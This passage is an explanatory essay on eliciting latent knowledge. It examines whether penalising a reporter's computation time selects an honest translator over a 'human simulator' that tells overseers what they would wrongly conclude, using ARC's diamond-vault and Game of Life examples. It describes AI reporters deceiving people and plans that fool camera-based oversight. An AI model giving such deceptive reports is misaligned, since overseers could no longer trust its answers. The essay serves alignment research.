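# Speed and computation-time penalties on latent knowledge reporters

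## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people training it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, named the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) went through a series of possible solutions and explained how each might fail. One was to penalize the part of the system that answers questions for the computation it uses. The idea was that looking up an answer takes less computation than imitating a person who reasons towards it.

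Whether that theory holds depends on how two imaginary question-answerers work, one that is honest and one that tells people what they would have concluded anyway. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stricter oversight, still uses the pair to explain the ELK problem.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many actuators, which are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor. People (or a model trained on their ratings) judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage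 looks best.

They judge only the footage, so a plan that ends with a thief leaving a fake on the pedestal, or one that hacks the camera, can look as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool those too, leaving the owner to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

Suppose someone hacks the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft, and the predictor correctly forecasts this. The predictor's internal state must contain information about the hack, called latent knowledge, or the forecast would have been wrong. The proposal is to attach a *reporter*, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the reporter is honest, the owner can reject any plan for which the answer is no,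 without understanding how the theft worked.

To train a reporter, the trainers need example questions with correct answers, and people can supply the answers only when they can tell what happened. So the trainers collect episodes in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was clumsy enough to see. People watch these episodes and answer the questions, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The trainers hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

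### How each reporter reaches its answer

To describe what a reporter might compute, we need a picture of how the predictor and the human each model the world. Christiano and colleagues use a *Bayes net* for both, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first.

A very small one has three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond was stolen, whether the camera was hacked, and whether the footage shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two to the third. Theft has a probability of 10%, hacking has a probability of 2% independently of theft, and the footage shows a diamond whenever the diamond is there or the camera is hacked. It is easy to go forwards along the arrows by choosing values for theft and hacking and then working out what the footage shows.

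*Inference* means working out the probable values of unobserved variables from observed ones, which here means reasoning backwards from the footage to what happened. A viewer who sees a diamond in the footage can rule out a theft with a working camera. That leaves either a safe diamond (90%) or a theft with a hacked camera (10% of 2%, or 0.2%), so the probability of theft is now 0.2 divided by 90.2, or about 0.2%. The viewer concludes that the diamond is safe, which is good reasoning given what they know.

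Three yes-or-no variables give only eight possible worlds to list. Each additional variable doubles the list, and at 300 variables it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so anyone reasoning about a realistic situation has to approximate.

The predictor and the human could also have different nets. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has already done its own inference to forecast the footage by the time anyone asks a question.

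The honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, works like this:

1. It reads the predictor's conclusions about what occupies each point in space.
2. It finds the points that hold the diamond and checks which of the human's values they fall under.
3. It sets the human's variable to that value and answers from it.

The footage plays no part in the answer. The bad reporter is the *human simulator*, and it takes another route:

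1. It copies three things out of the predictor's state: the earlier footage, the sequence of actions and the forecast footage.
2. It enters these as observations in a copy of the human's Bayes net.
3. It does the inference the human would do on seeing them, and answers from the result.

Everything else the predictor worked out goes unused, including the location of the diamond. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from ARC's contest for new ideas, describes both reporters as ways of filling in the human's net from the predictor's. The direct translator fills it in with what the human should believe given everything the predictor has worked out, and the human simulator fills it in with what the human would believe after watching the video.

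People labelled only the training cases they could follow, so their beliefs about those cases were true. A reporter that reproduces their beliefs therefore gives the same answers in training as one that reports the facts.

The two reporters give different answers when people can't detect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues suggest a plan that exploits some fact about transistors, unknown to any human, to corrupt the camera's memory through actions that look harmless. The predictor's state represents the diamond as being in a robber's pack, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator starts from the flawless footage and harmless-looking actions, does much the same calculation as the viewer above, and answers that the diamond is in the room.

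The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that have identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds because it works from the same observations. With that reporter installed, the system again searches for plans that look good, including some that fool people.

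### Why the training loss leaves a tie

Training a reporter lowers its *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the human labels. If the two reporters give the same answers to every training question, they have the same loss, so training could produce either one.

Better labels would catch the original human simulator, which imitated an ordinary viewer, but not an upgraded one. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned a fake heist do the labelling, since they know what they did, or giving the labellers AI assistants that teach them more about the world. With either change, a simulator that does the best inference it can in the better-informed human's net would still match all the labels. It would fail only on tampering that even the better-informed human could not recognise, and those are the cases where the owner needs the reporter.

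So they turn to *regularizers*. A regularizer is a term added to the loss that penalizes some property of the model other than wrong answers. Training then minimizes

total = loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. Write R_D for the direct translator's penalty and R_H for the human simulator's. When the losses are equal they cancel, and the direct translator has the lower total exactly when R_D is less than R_H. In a straight comparison between the two, the size of λ makes no difference. The penalty is a tie-breaker, and even a slight advantage is enough. It does have to measure something about how the reporter computes its answers, since the answers themselves are the same.

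All this assumes that the labels contain no errors. Suppose the labellers missed tampering in a few training episodes. The human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores well, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the true answer. If such errors make the human simulator's loss before the penalty lower by ε, the direct translator wins only if λ × (R_H − R_D) is greater than ε. Raising λ can compensate, but if λ is too large, a fast reporter that answers badly will beat both of them.

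Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real labels have errors, but they set the matter aside for several reasons. Perfect labels would not solve the problem, because both reporters would still give the same answers in training. A regularizer that favoured the direct translator under perfect labels would also work with some small rate of error, and until that rate is known, it is hard to say how clean the data must be. They also think there are decent ways to reduce errors. Trainers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, and they could train an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. The required error rate could be very low; for a billion labels to contain no errors, it would have to be below about one in a billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about essentially the same problem earlier, put more weight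 on data quality, and Christiano and colleagues describe the difference as one about what to work on first.

Assuming perfect labels makes it easier for a regularizer to succeed. Labeling errors of this kind favor the human simulator and never the direct translator, so a penalty that fails to select the direct translator with perfect labels will also fail with flawed ones. A penalty that succeeds with perfect labels may still fail with flawed ones if it favors the direct translator by too small a margin to offset the human simulator's better fit to the errors.

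### What counts as a failure

ARC judges proposals by a two-person game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable predictor, a conceivable human and a bad reporter that the method might produce for them. The builder can reply that the case is incoherent or that the method would actually produce the honest reporter. If that reply fails, the method fails as a worst-case solution and the builder must propose another. A single plausible case is enough, even if it is unlikely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later commentary on the game, describes it as close to the ordinary method of philosophy and favors viewing the players as cooperating, since both want a method that works.

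The breaker has to argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the right answer. A case in which the reporter is merely ignorant does not count. The diamond case meets all three conditions. The question is about a concrete object, a swapped diamond is clearly not in the room, and the predictor could forecast the footage correctly only by keeping track of the swap.

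The standard explains why so much of the argument concerns Bayes nets, even though Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor would be far messier. They argue that a network might sometimes reason roughly like a Bayes net about some parts of the world, and that a method meant to work for any predictor has to work on a Bayes net too. They add that it would be odd for a method to work on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one. That seems a good reason to start with tidy cases, but it gives little idea of how often a failure would occur in a real system.

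Christiano and colleagues are this strict because they worry that methods which work on systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find replacements. Testing an idea on paper is also much quicker than building it. Whether any method can meet the standard is an open question, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%. A method that fails this standard may still be worth using. In their sketch of what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI tomorrow, Christiano and colleagues include several regularizers that they had already shown to fail on paper.

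### Short programs and fast programs

A regularizer could penalize at least two properties of a reporter, and they are easily confused. The *complexity* of a program is the length of its shortest description, and its *computation time* is how long it runs.

A simple program can take an enormous amount of time to run. For example, a program that opens a locked file by trying every combination of eight lowercase letters until one works needs only a few lines. At a million guesses a second, it could take about two and a half days. Changing the 8 to a 12 makes the program one character longer, but it could then take about 3,000 years.

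A phone directory with a million names in alphabetical order is the opposite. The program has to contain every name and number, so its description is huge and can't be shortened much. But it can find a number quickly by opening the directory in the middle, checking which half the name is in, and repeating with that half, which takes about twenty steps.

Christiano and colleagues treat the complexity and speed penalties as separate regularizers. In their sample code, the complexity penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, which roughly approximates description length and is the same for every question. The speed penalty is the time the reporter takes to answer the current question.

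A predictor can also have simple rules but many variables. One example is a predictor that models a room atom by atom. The same few laws govern every atom, so the rules take little space to write down, though the atoms' starting positions may take much more. Yet the net has a vast number of variables. A cleaner example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three short rules. An object that a human observer sees as one thing moving across the grid may be a pattern of thousands of cells, and a direct translator has to check every one of them to report the object.

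## The case that honest reporting takes less computation

The human simulator may need much more computation to predict a human's answer than the honest reporter needs to check thousands of cells and report one object. If so, trainers could tell the two reporters apart by how long they take, even on questions where they give the same answer.

Trainers do need information beyond the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback can't guarantee an honest system if the feedback depends only on how the system behaves, even when all the feedback in training is correct. One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about sunshine. Its developers can't check the answers against the sunshine itself because they have only measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed.

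Computation time depends on how a system reaches its answers, so the theorem does not rule out a speed penalty. But it is no evidence that one would work, because Friedl and colleagues assume that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world and set aside differences in computing power.

### Charging for time

For each question, Christiano and colleagues propose to minimize

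total = answer loss + λ × computation time.

In their sample code, one training step goes roughly like this:

1. The program picks a training episode, which consists of the earlier footage, the actions and the footage that followed.
2. A person asks a question about it that they think has a clear answer.
3. The predictor works out what happened in the episode and records it as a list of numbers, z.
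4. The reporter receives the question and z, and answers.
5. The person scores the answer. A good one has a loss of zero.
6. The program adds λ times the duration of step 4, and training adjusts the reporter to lower the total.

The penalty counts only the computation the reporter does while answering. The predictor may have used a great deal of computation to produce z, but the reporter receives z as an input, so that work is not penalized.

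The code uses a stopwatch, though Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and the input. Training adjusts each parameter in whichever direction lowers the total, which requires information about how the time would change with the parameters, and a stopwatch reading doesn't provide that. The parameters also have to affect the time. If a network puts every question through the same fixed layers, all reporters take equally long and the penalty has no effect.

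Instead of using a penalty, trainers can set a hard limit on the reporter's computation per question and look for the lowest answer loss within it. The limit excludes the human simulator and keeps the direct translator only if it falls between the amounts of computation they need, so trainers need some idea of those amounts. A penalty doesn't require this, since any positive λ breaks an exact tie in answer loss. But when some labels are wrong, a limit has the advantage that a reporter that needs too much computation can't make up for it by reproducing the labelers' mistakes, as it could with a penalty.

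Christiano and colleagues penalize computation separately for each question. This matters because the human simulator can easily reuse its work across questions. Once it has computed everything a person would believe about an episode, it can answer a hundred questions about that episode with little more computation than it needs for one. A single penalty for all hundred would remove most of the simulator's disadvantage. With one question per training step, it is penalized for the full computation every time.

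### Looking up an answer

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is in the room. A person who sees it in the footage also has some view on whether the camera works, which depends on whether anyone touched the camera, which depends on who was in the building, and so on. The human simulator has to reproduce the conclusion the person draws from all this. Christiano and colleagues say that it has to do inference in the entire human Bayes net to answer even one question. That may be slightly too strong, because an efficient procedure could skip variables that are irrelevant to the question, but in a realistic model many variables are relevant.

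The direct translator only looks up what the predictor has inferred, so it doesn't need a model of how people reason about cameras. The Alignment Research Center relied on the same contrast when it suggested in its prize results that the human simulator has to do a lot of computation similar to a human's.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human's net has 10^6 nodes and inference takes 10^3 sweeps, each of which updates every node once based on its neighbors. If an update takes one operation, the human simulator needs 10^9 operations to answer a question. Suppose the predictor's net has 10^9 nodes and the direct translator reads 1% of them at one operation each, which takes 10^7 operations. The translator then uses a hundredth as many operations as the simulator, even though it works with a net 1,000 times larger. It would have to read every node in the predictor's net to use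 as many operations as the simulator.

On a computer that does a billion operations per second, the simulator takes one second and the translator takes a hundredth of a second. Christiano and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their sample code, so the penalties would be 0.1 for the simulator and 0.001 for the translator. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the translator would still have the lower total loss if almost one label in ten were wrong and the simulator reproduced every error. With perfect labels, a reporter that instantly answers "yes" to everything would have a lower total loss than the translator only if "yes" were correct more than 99.9% of the time.

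These margins are comfortable, but they depend entirely on the invented numbers.

### Reusing the predictor's work

The look-up argument would fail for a large enough predictor if the human simulator used a fixed amount of computation, because reading even 1% of the predictor's nodes would take more. Christiano and colleagues reply that the amount may not be fixed. Exact inference in a realistic model is infeasible, so a simulator can keep improving its answers by doing more inference, and the simulator they have in mind does the best inference it can.

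However, the predictor has finished its inference before the question arrives. The translator uses the results, while the simulator has to do its own inference, which counts toward its computation time. As computers become more powerful, the predictor can do more inference, and the translator benefits without having to do that inference itself.

Suppose the person who planned the fake heist in Christiano and colleagues' example hacked the camera through an obscure software vulnerability. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability. The translator can then read the vulnerability from the predictor's state. A simulator that is good enough at inference could still match the planner's label, but it would have to find the vulnerability for itself. It could save time by reading the predictor's state too, but then it would be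 doing some translation.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay mostly skeptical of speed penalties, puts the argument in terms of accuracy. Neither reporter can do perfect inference with finite computation, so the quality of its answers depends on how much inference they are based on. Given the same time to answer, the translator has an advantage because it can use the predictor's work. In the invented example, a hard limit of 10^7 operations would give the translator all the time it needs, but the simulator would have to stop after 10 of its 1,000 sweeps.

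The translator's advantage can also grow. Suppose that better-informed people label harder episodes, and the simulator now needs 10^5 sweeps, or 10^11 operations, to match their labels. The predictor's net has grown tenfold to 10^10 nodes, and the translator still reads 1% of them, which takes 10^8 operations. The translator now uses 1,000 times fewer operations than the simulator, up from 100 times fewer. If the predictor's net had grown by a larger factor than the simulator's computation, the translator's advantage would have shrunk. The argument also depends on the training set including questions that the simulator gets wrong when it stops early, because otherwise the simulator could skip the extra inference.

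What trainers count as computation also matters. The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers a version of the reuse argument and objects that it depends on penalizing either the *depth* of a circuit, meaning its longest chain of sequential steps, or the running time of a step-by-step program. In the invented example, the simulator's 1,000 sweeps have to happen in order, since each starts from the results of the last. The translator can read its 10^7 nodes all at once. If it only has to check whether any of them holds the diamond, it can combine the results in pairs, then combine those in pairs, and so on, finishing in 24 rounds. Measured by depth, the translator takes about 40 times less computation than the simulator instead of 100 times less, but its depth grows by only one round each time the number of nodes doubles.

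### Why reuse saves more time than description

A reader of Christiano and colleagues' proposal asked why they made this argument only about time. If the translator can reuse the predictor's computation, it doesn't have to contain instructions for it, so it should also have a shorter description.

Paul Christiano replied that the translator saves at most the length of a description of the human's model, and that this length doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. The saving in time can be as large as all the computation used for inference in the human's model, and that amount can grow as computers improve. A simulator can run far longer without needing a much longer description, like the program that tries every combination of letters.

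This assumes that the human's model stays about the same size, which was questioned in another exchange. More computing power could also give the labelers better AI assistants. If those assistants teach people more about the world, a simulator of those people needs a longer description, so the ceiling rises.

Christiano agreed that something similar applies to complexity, and said he didn't have very strong views on the difference. But he had two reasons to expect more from computation time. He thought it plausible that trainers could keep finding problems that take more computation, whereas there might be a limit to how complex a picture of the world people could build through science. He also imagined that the assistants would share most of their parameters with the predictor, and so would add little complexity to it.

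He thought trainers could use far more computation to label a question than the reporter could use to answer it, since they might not need many good labels to rule out bad reporters. A simulator would then have to match the results of a much larger computation than its own, although this helps the translator only if the predictor has worked out the answers.

### If honesty is not the fastest policy

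Even if translation takes much less computation than imitation, the fastest reporter may not be completely honest. It could translate most of the time and use shortcuts otherwise. For example, it might answer "yes" whenever the footage shows the owner holding the diamond, without checking anything else. If nobody forged such footage in the training episodes, the shortcut would always be right and would save time. After training, the reporter would also answer "yes" when a plan forged the footage.

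Christiano and colleagues accept that honest reporting may not be exactly optimal. Their weaker aim is for the reporter with the lowest total to contain the direct translation, even if it also uses shortcuts. They think the hardest part of the problem is finding any training objective for which direct translation is a useful answer. A method for separating the translation from the shortcuts could be developed afterwards.

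They thought it was plausible that they could improve their regularizers enough for a typical bad reporter to work this way, but put the chance below 50%. They were most optimistic about combining the speed penalty with other terms.

The weaker aim is easier to achieve with a speed penalty, since translation no longer has to be faster than every possible mixture of methods. It only has to save enough time on some of the training questions to be worth including. But if imitation takes less computation on every training question, the fastest reporter will not contain a translation to extract.

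## The case that honest reporting takes more computation

The human simulator works in the human's net, which may stay the same size while engineers build larger predictors for the translator to read. Finding the answer in the predictor would then eventually take longer than imitating the human, and a speed penalty would select the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues raised this counterexample directly after proposing the penalty.

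### Where the crossover lies

In the invented example, the simulator needs 10^9 operations to answer a question, and the translator reads 1% of the predictor's nodes at one operation each. If the predictor's net instead has 10^13 nodes, the translator needs 10^11 operations, 100 times as many as the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention a net of this size and say it is quite possible that almost any question would require looking at many of its nodes.

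If the translator reads a fraction f of N nodes and the simulator needs C operations, the two take equally long when N = C / f. Here, N is 10^9 / 0.01, or 10^11 nodes.

| Nodes in the predictor's net | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations | Faster reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^9 | Translator, by a factor of 100 |
| 10^11 | 10^9 | 10^9 | Neither |
| 10^13 | 10^11 | 10^9 | Simulator, by a factor of 100 |

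Beyond the crossover, adjusting the penalty doesn't help. At a billion operations per second and a λ of 0.1, the translator's penalty is 10 and the simulator's is 0.1. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, even a reporter that instantly answers every question wrongly has a lower total loss than the translator. With a smaller λ, the simulator's penalty is still lower, and any hard limit long enough for the translator to finish is also long enough for the simulator.

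The argument rests on two premises, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists both among the difficulties that a new proposal has to overcome or show to be impossible. The first is that each node in the human's net depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's net, however large the predictor's net gets. The second is that the simulator can easily do inference good enough to match the translator's answers. In this contest, the human's net already includes whatever people learn with the help of AI assistants. But trainers have a limited budget for those assistants, so the predictor can still learn to represent things that people don't understand.

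The constant fraction is a strong assumption. If the translator needed to read only the square root of the number of nodes, a predictor with 10^13 nodes would require about 3 million operations, and the crossover would move to 10^18 nodes. If the translator needed to read a fixed number of nodes, there would be no crossover.

Suppose the predictor with a variable for every point in space models a vault that is a cube 10 meters wide. With 10^9 points, neighboring points are a centimeter apart, and with 10^13 they are about half a millimeter apart. A translator that checks every point does 10,000 times more work on the finer grid. But it could check only points a centimeter apart and still find any diamond two centimeters wide. The counterexample works only if the translator needs the extra detail.

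### Objects made of cells

Christiano and colleagues work through a case like this in the Game of Life, whose cells are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts in terms of objects. One type of object, D, has five live cells and moves diagonally. When a D crosses from one block to the next, the first block's count ends up five lower and the second's five higher, so people can infer that something of that size has moved. They also have two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for patterns they find confusing.

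The predictor has learned the real rules and has no variable for a D. It assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid, discards every history that would not have produced the observed counts, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Someone then asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place at a certain time.

The direct translator answers as follows:

1. It looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object.
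2. It goes to the right time and place in each remaining history and compares the cells there with the pattern.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that match.

The human simulator never looks for the pattern:

1. It extracts the block counts from each remaining history.
2. It works out which histories of objects a person would consider possible given those counts, and how likely each one is.
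3. It adds up the probability that the person would give to the object being there, weighted by the probability of each cell history.

Suppose two histories remain, each with a probability of 50%. They have identical counts, but only one contains the object. The translator outputs 50%. The simulator outputs 95% if a person who saw those counts would be 95% sure that the object was there.

To compare the reporters' running times, Christiano and colleagues assume that these steps take very little computation, except for the translator's pattern matching and the simulator's human inference. The translator has to check every cell in the pattern, so its matching time grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to check observations against histories of objects. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as objects get larger, so the inference time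 grows more slowly than the number of cells. They conclude that for large enough objects, the translator could need more computation than the simulator.

This argument depends mostly on the coarsening. Suppose an object fills a square 10,000 cells wide, which is 10^8 cells or 100 blocks. If the object becomes ten times wider, it has 10^10 cells. If the blocks also become ten times wider, the object still covers 100 of them, so the translator has to check 100 times as many cells while the simulator has the same number of counts to explain. If the blocks stay the same size, the object covers 10,000 of them. Assuming that human inference takes time proportional to the number of counts, both reporters then do 100 times more work, so the faster one remains faster.

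The argument also assumes that extracting the counts takes little computation. Counting the live cells in one block means reading a million cells, and a simulator that did this for every block would read at least as many cells as the translator. Christiano and colleagues reason that observations should be easy to extract because they are made by and for humans. That seems right if the predictor has kept the counts it used to rule out histories, because the simulator can then read them directly. But their sample code extracts the counts again from the cells.

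The translator may also have shortcuts. It can usually stop after a few mismatched cells if the object is absent. If the object is present, the translator has to check every cell to be certain, but it could check a random sample instead. If 1% of a pattern's cells were wrong, a sample of 1,000 cells would miss all the errors less than once in 20,000 tries, whatever the pattern's size. Such a reporter would still do something close to direct translation, which may be enough for the weaker aim of finding a translation inside the fastest reporter. However, the sample would almost always miss a single wrong cell, and in the Game of Life one wrong cell can make a moving object fall apart. So the counterexample is strongest for objects in which every cell matters.

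The argument also assumes that the predictor reasons only about individual cells. A predictor that saved time by treating a moving object as a unit would have a variable for that object, and the translator could read that variable without checking any cells.

### The translator's cost relative to the predictor's

If honest translation can take unlimited computation, there is a problem even without a speed penalty. Another alignment researcher objected that ELK would then be intractable, because trainers could at best hope for an approximate translation. On this view, a solution to ELK needs an argument that the correct translation can't take too much computation.

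The answer depends on what counts as knowledge, and the same researcher distinguished three standards. The most demanding includes everything that could be inferred from the predictor's state. For example, if the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to work out how they fall. Such a reporter would be more informative than the predictor, which is safe but may require an enormous amount of simulation.

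A more modest standard counts only information that a program can get from the predictor's state without too much trouble. A readable book about a sorting method would count, but an encrypted copy would not. In the proposed formula, a program of length K that runs for time T has to satisfy

K + log T < L,

where L is a chosen threshold. The logarithm makes this far more lenient about time than a speed penalty is. In the invented example with 10^13 nodes, the translator takes 100 times longer than the simulator. With logarithms to base 2, that adds less than 7 to the total, the same as making the program 7 bits longer. A translator could easily meet this standard and still lose to the simulator under a penalty proportional to time. The program may also be hard to find, even if it is easy to run once someone has found it.

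The least demanding standard requires the system to know that it has the knowledge. The idea is that a system can deceive people deliberately only if it knows that a slightly different version of itself could tell them the truth. This standard might limit how hard the translation is to find as well as how hard it is to run, but the researcher had not defined the standard formally.

Paul Christiano replied that the translator's computation should be compared with the predictor's. He agreed that the translator might need arbitrarily large amounts of computation, but didn't think it could need arbitrarily more than the predictor. For example, it might always need 0.1% as much. That amount grows without limit as the predictor grows, but anyone who has enough compute to run the predictor can also run the translator.

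This makes ELK look more tractable, but it doesn't fix the speed penalty. If the predictor uses 10^13 operations, a translator that uses 0.1% as many needs 10^10, ten times what the simulator needs in the invented example. Trainers would hardly notice the extra computation, but the penalty would still favor the simulator.

Christiano hoped for a limit on the translator's computation because, in his view, a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to make better predictions. The translator would then need no more computation than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. The translator may need far less than this upper limit, whereas the counterexample requires its computation to keep growing.

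A later analysis of the exchange objected that this limit covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries without working out whether the diamond is inside. A useful reporter has to do that calculation itself. For the diamond, this is a simple comparison, which fits easily within the computation Christiano allows for the human's model. The objection has more force for questions that require long chains of reasoning, where the extra work could be much greater. But the further the reporter has to reason beyond what the predictor has used, the less clear it is that the predictor knew the answer.

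The analysis also raised a question about Christiano's definition of knowledge. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera. What happens behind the screen no longer affects the footage, so by this definition the predictor doesn't know about it. This limits what the owner can learn, but the predictor still needs to represent the screen to forecast the footage. An honest reporter could therefore say that the camera no longer shows the room, which is reason enough to reject the plan.

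The same analysis argued that answering any one question honestly takes a limited amount of computation. The reporter can split the question into simpler ones and keep splitting them until it can read every answer directly from the predictor. The total computation this takes is an upper limit on what an honest answer requires. No single limit covers every possible question, since someone can always ask a harder one, but the owner of a vault may need answers to only a few. Honest answers to those questions are therefore possible in principle, though the limit could still be far above the computation the simulator uses.

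According to the analysis, a training method must account for the predictor even with such a limit. Two predictors might make the same forecast while only one represents a theft, so a method that ignores this difference could select an honest reporter for one and a human simulator for the other. The analysis concluded that this rules out many proposals that only penalize the reporter's structure. One reader doubted this, because a reporter trained on one predictor and attached to another would probably produce nonsense instead of a human's beliefs. The doubt seems justified for a speed penalty, since training scores the reporter on a particular predictor's states, but the penalty can still fail by favoring the simulator on that predictor.

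### The limit and finite systems

The counterexample shows that if the simulator's computation time stays fixed and the translator's grows without limit, the simulator is faster once the predictor is large enough. It doesn't show that any particular predictor is that large. If the translator in the invented example read one node in a million instead of one in a hundred, the crossover would be at 10^15 nodes, so the translator would still be faster for a predictor with 10^13 nodes.

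Under the worst-case standard of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the location of the crossover hardly matters, because one conceivable predictor beyond it would defeat the proposal. ARC used the same premise in its prize results to argue against a proposal to reward reporters for varied answers. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, a bad reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick a different story that fits the footage each time. This would be faster than translating and would make its answers more varied.

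The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took a different approach to ELK, looking for the reasons behind correlations in a model's output. It illustrated this approach by identifying gliders, five-cell objects that move diagonally in the Game of Life. It also described formalizing the presumption of independence as central to its work on ELK. The presumption is roughly that quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC did not retract the counterexample when it changed its approach.

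For a system that someone might actually build, the size of the crossover is what matters. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that models a room in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in the room. Each new layer between people and the underlying physics, such as molecules or atoms, could make the translation more complicated. But they call the example unrealistic and say the translation can't keep getting more complicated indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They made this point about the translator's description, but a finite world also limits how many layers the translator has to work through.

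Real predictors may also use concepts close to human ones, especially if they learn from human language. A predictor that already has a concept of a person would need little translation to count the people in a room. The argument against relying on this is that, with enough computation, simulating every air molecule would give better forecasts than reasoning in human concepts, so the best concepts for prediction should eventually differ from ours. Nobody knows whether this would happen before or after systems became capable enough to be dangerous.

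The crossover also moves further away if the simulator's cost grows.

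## Whether training questions can make imitation expensive

The simulator in the invented example needs 10^9 operations because it can match the labels with 10^3 sweeps of the human's net, each updating 10^6 nodes. If the trainers find harder questions that require 10^6 sweeps, imitation takes 10^12 operations. The translator for a predictor with 10^13 nodes still needs 10^11, so it is then ten times faster than the simulator instead of 100 times slower.

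The crossover has moved from 10^11 nodes to 10^14, but with a predictor larger than that, the simulator would again take less computation than the translator. To prevent this, the trainers have to make the questions harder as the predictor grows. The translator reads 1% of the predictor's N nodes and each of the simulator's sweeps takes 10^6 operations, so the simulator has to need more than N / 10^8 sweeps. That is 10^5 sweeps for 10^13 nodes, and the number grows in proportion to N.

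The large-predictor counterexample therefore works only if human inference takes a fixed amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that the amount would be fixed if exact inference in the human's net were feasible, since the simulator would never need to do more than that. They think this is implausible because the real world contains inference problems whose difficulty grows exponentially.

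### Why exact inference is out of reach

A small net with this kind of problem is easy to build. Take 100 yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a long list of rules. A typical rule requires that variable 3 is yes, variable 17 is no, or variable 60 is yes. One more variable is yes only if the first 100 satisfy every rule. Working forwards, anyone can quickly pick values and check the rules. But if the last variable turns out to be yes, finding the probability that variable 1 is yes means working out which of about 10^30 combinations satisfy the rules. Computer scientists know of no method that does this quickly for every list of rules, and most believe that none exists.

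Exact inference can be quick even in a large net if there is only one path between any two variables. A person's beliefs about cameras, thieves and diamonds are unlikely to have that structure, since one fact usually bears on many others.

Exact inference in the human's net takes a fixed amount of computation, because the net has a fixed size. But with 10^6 yes-or-no nodes, a list of every possible world would have 2^1,000,000 entries, a number with about 300,000 digits, and no predictor will be large enough for that limit to matter. The simulator only needs to do enough inference for its answers to match the labels, and how much that takes depends on the questions the trainers ask.

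Whether training questions can make imitation require more computation also depends on the type of simulator. Christiano explained to a reader that the original simulator copied the human's inference, mistakes included, while the stronger one does the best inference it can. If the vault's operator exploits one of 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the original simulator may miss it, but the stronger simulator checks all 100.

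The simulator still can't do perfect inference, and Christiano saw some hope in that. Trainers might be able to create data on which the simulator makes mistakes, while the translator avoids them by reusing the predictor's work. He said that someone would have to describe a way to produce data with arbitrarily hard inference problems to turn this into a proposal.

### Questions that defeat both reporters

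Encryption is an obvious source of such problems. The operator could write a message, encrypt it with a 128-bit key and hold the ciphertext up to the camera. Because the operator knows the message, they can label a question about it. The simulator has only the ciphertext and would need about 10^22 years to try every key at a billion keys per second.

But the predictor also has only the ciphertext. If it can't break the cipher, its state doesn't contain the message, so the translator can't look it up. Both reporters get the question wrong, so neither gains an advantage. Christiano and colleagues use this case to argue that hard questions are not enough. They are unsure whether the simulator would have to solve any very hard problems to get a perfect loss, and especially unsure whether the translator would get any questions right that the simulator could not.

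A useful training question must be too hard for a fast simulator but feasible for the predictor. With 10^13 nodes, the translator needs 10^11 operations, and the predictor uses at least 10^13 if it updates every node. A question that takes 10^12 operations of inference is in the right range. One that takes 10^9 is too easy, and the encrypted message is far too hard.

The answer must also affect the footage, because otherwise the predictor can predict the footage without computing the answer. A vulnerability that someone uses to hack the camera meets this condition.

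### Other ways for a bad reporter to save time

Christiano and colleagues set two conditions. The questions must be in the right range, and translation must save at least as much time as any other change to the human simulator would.

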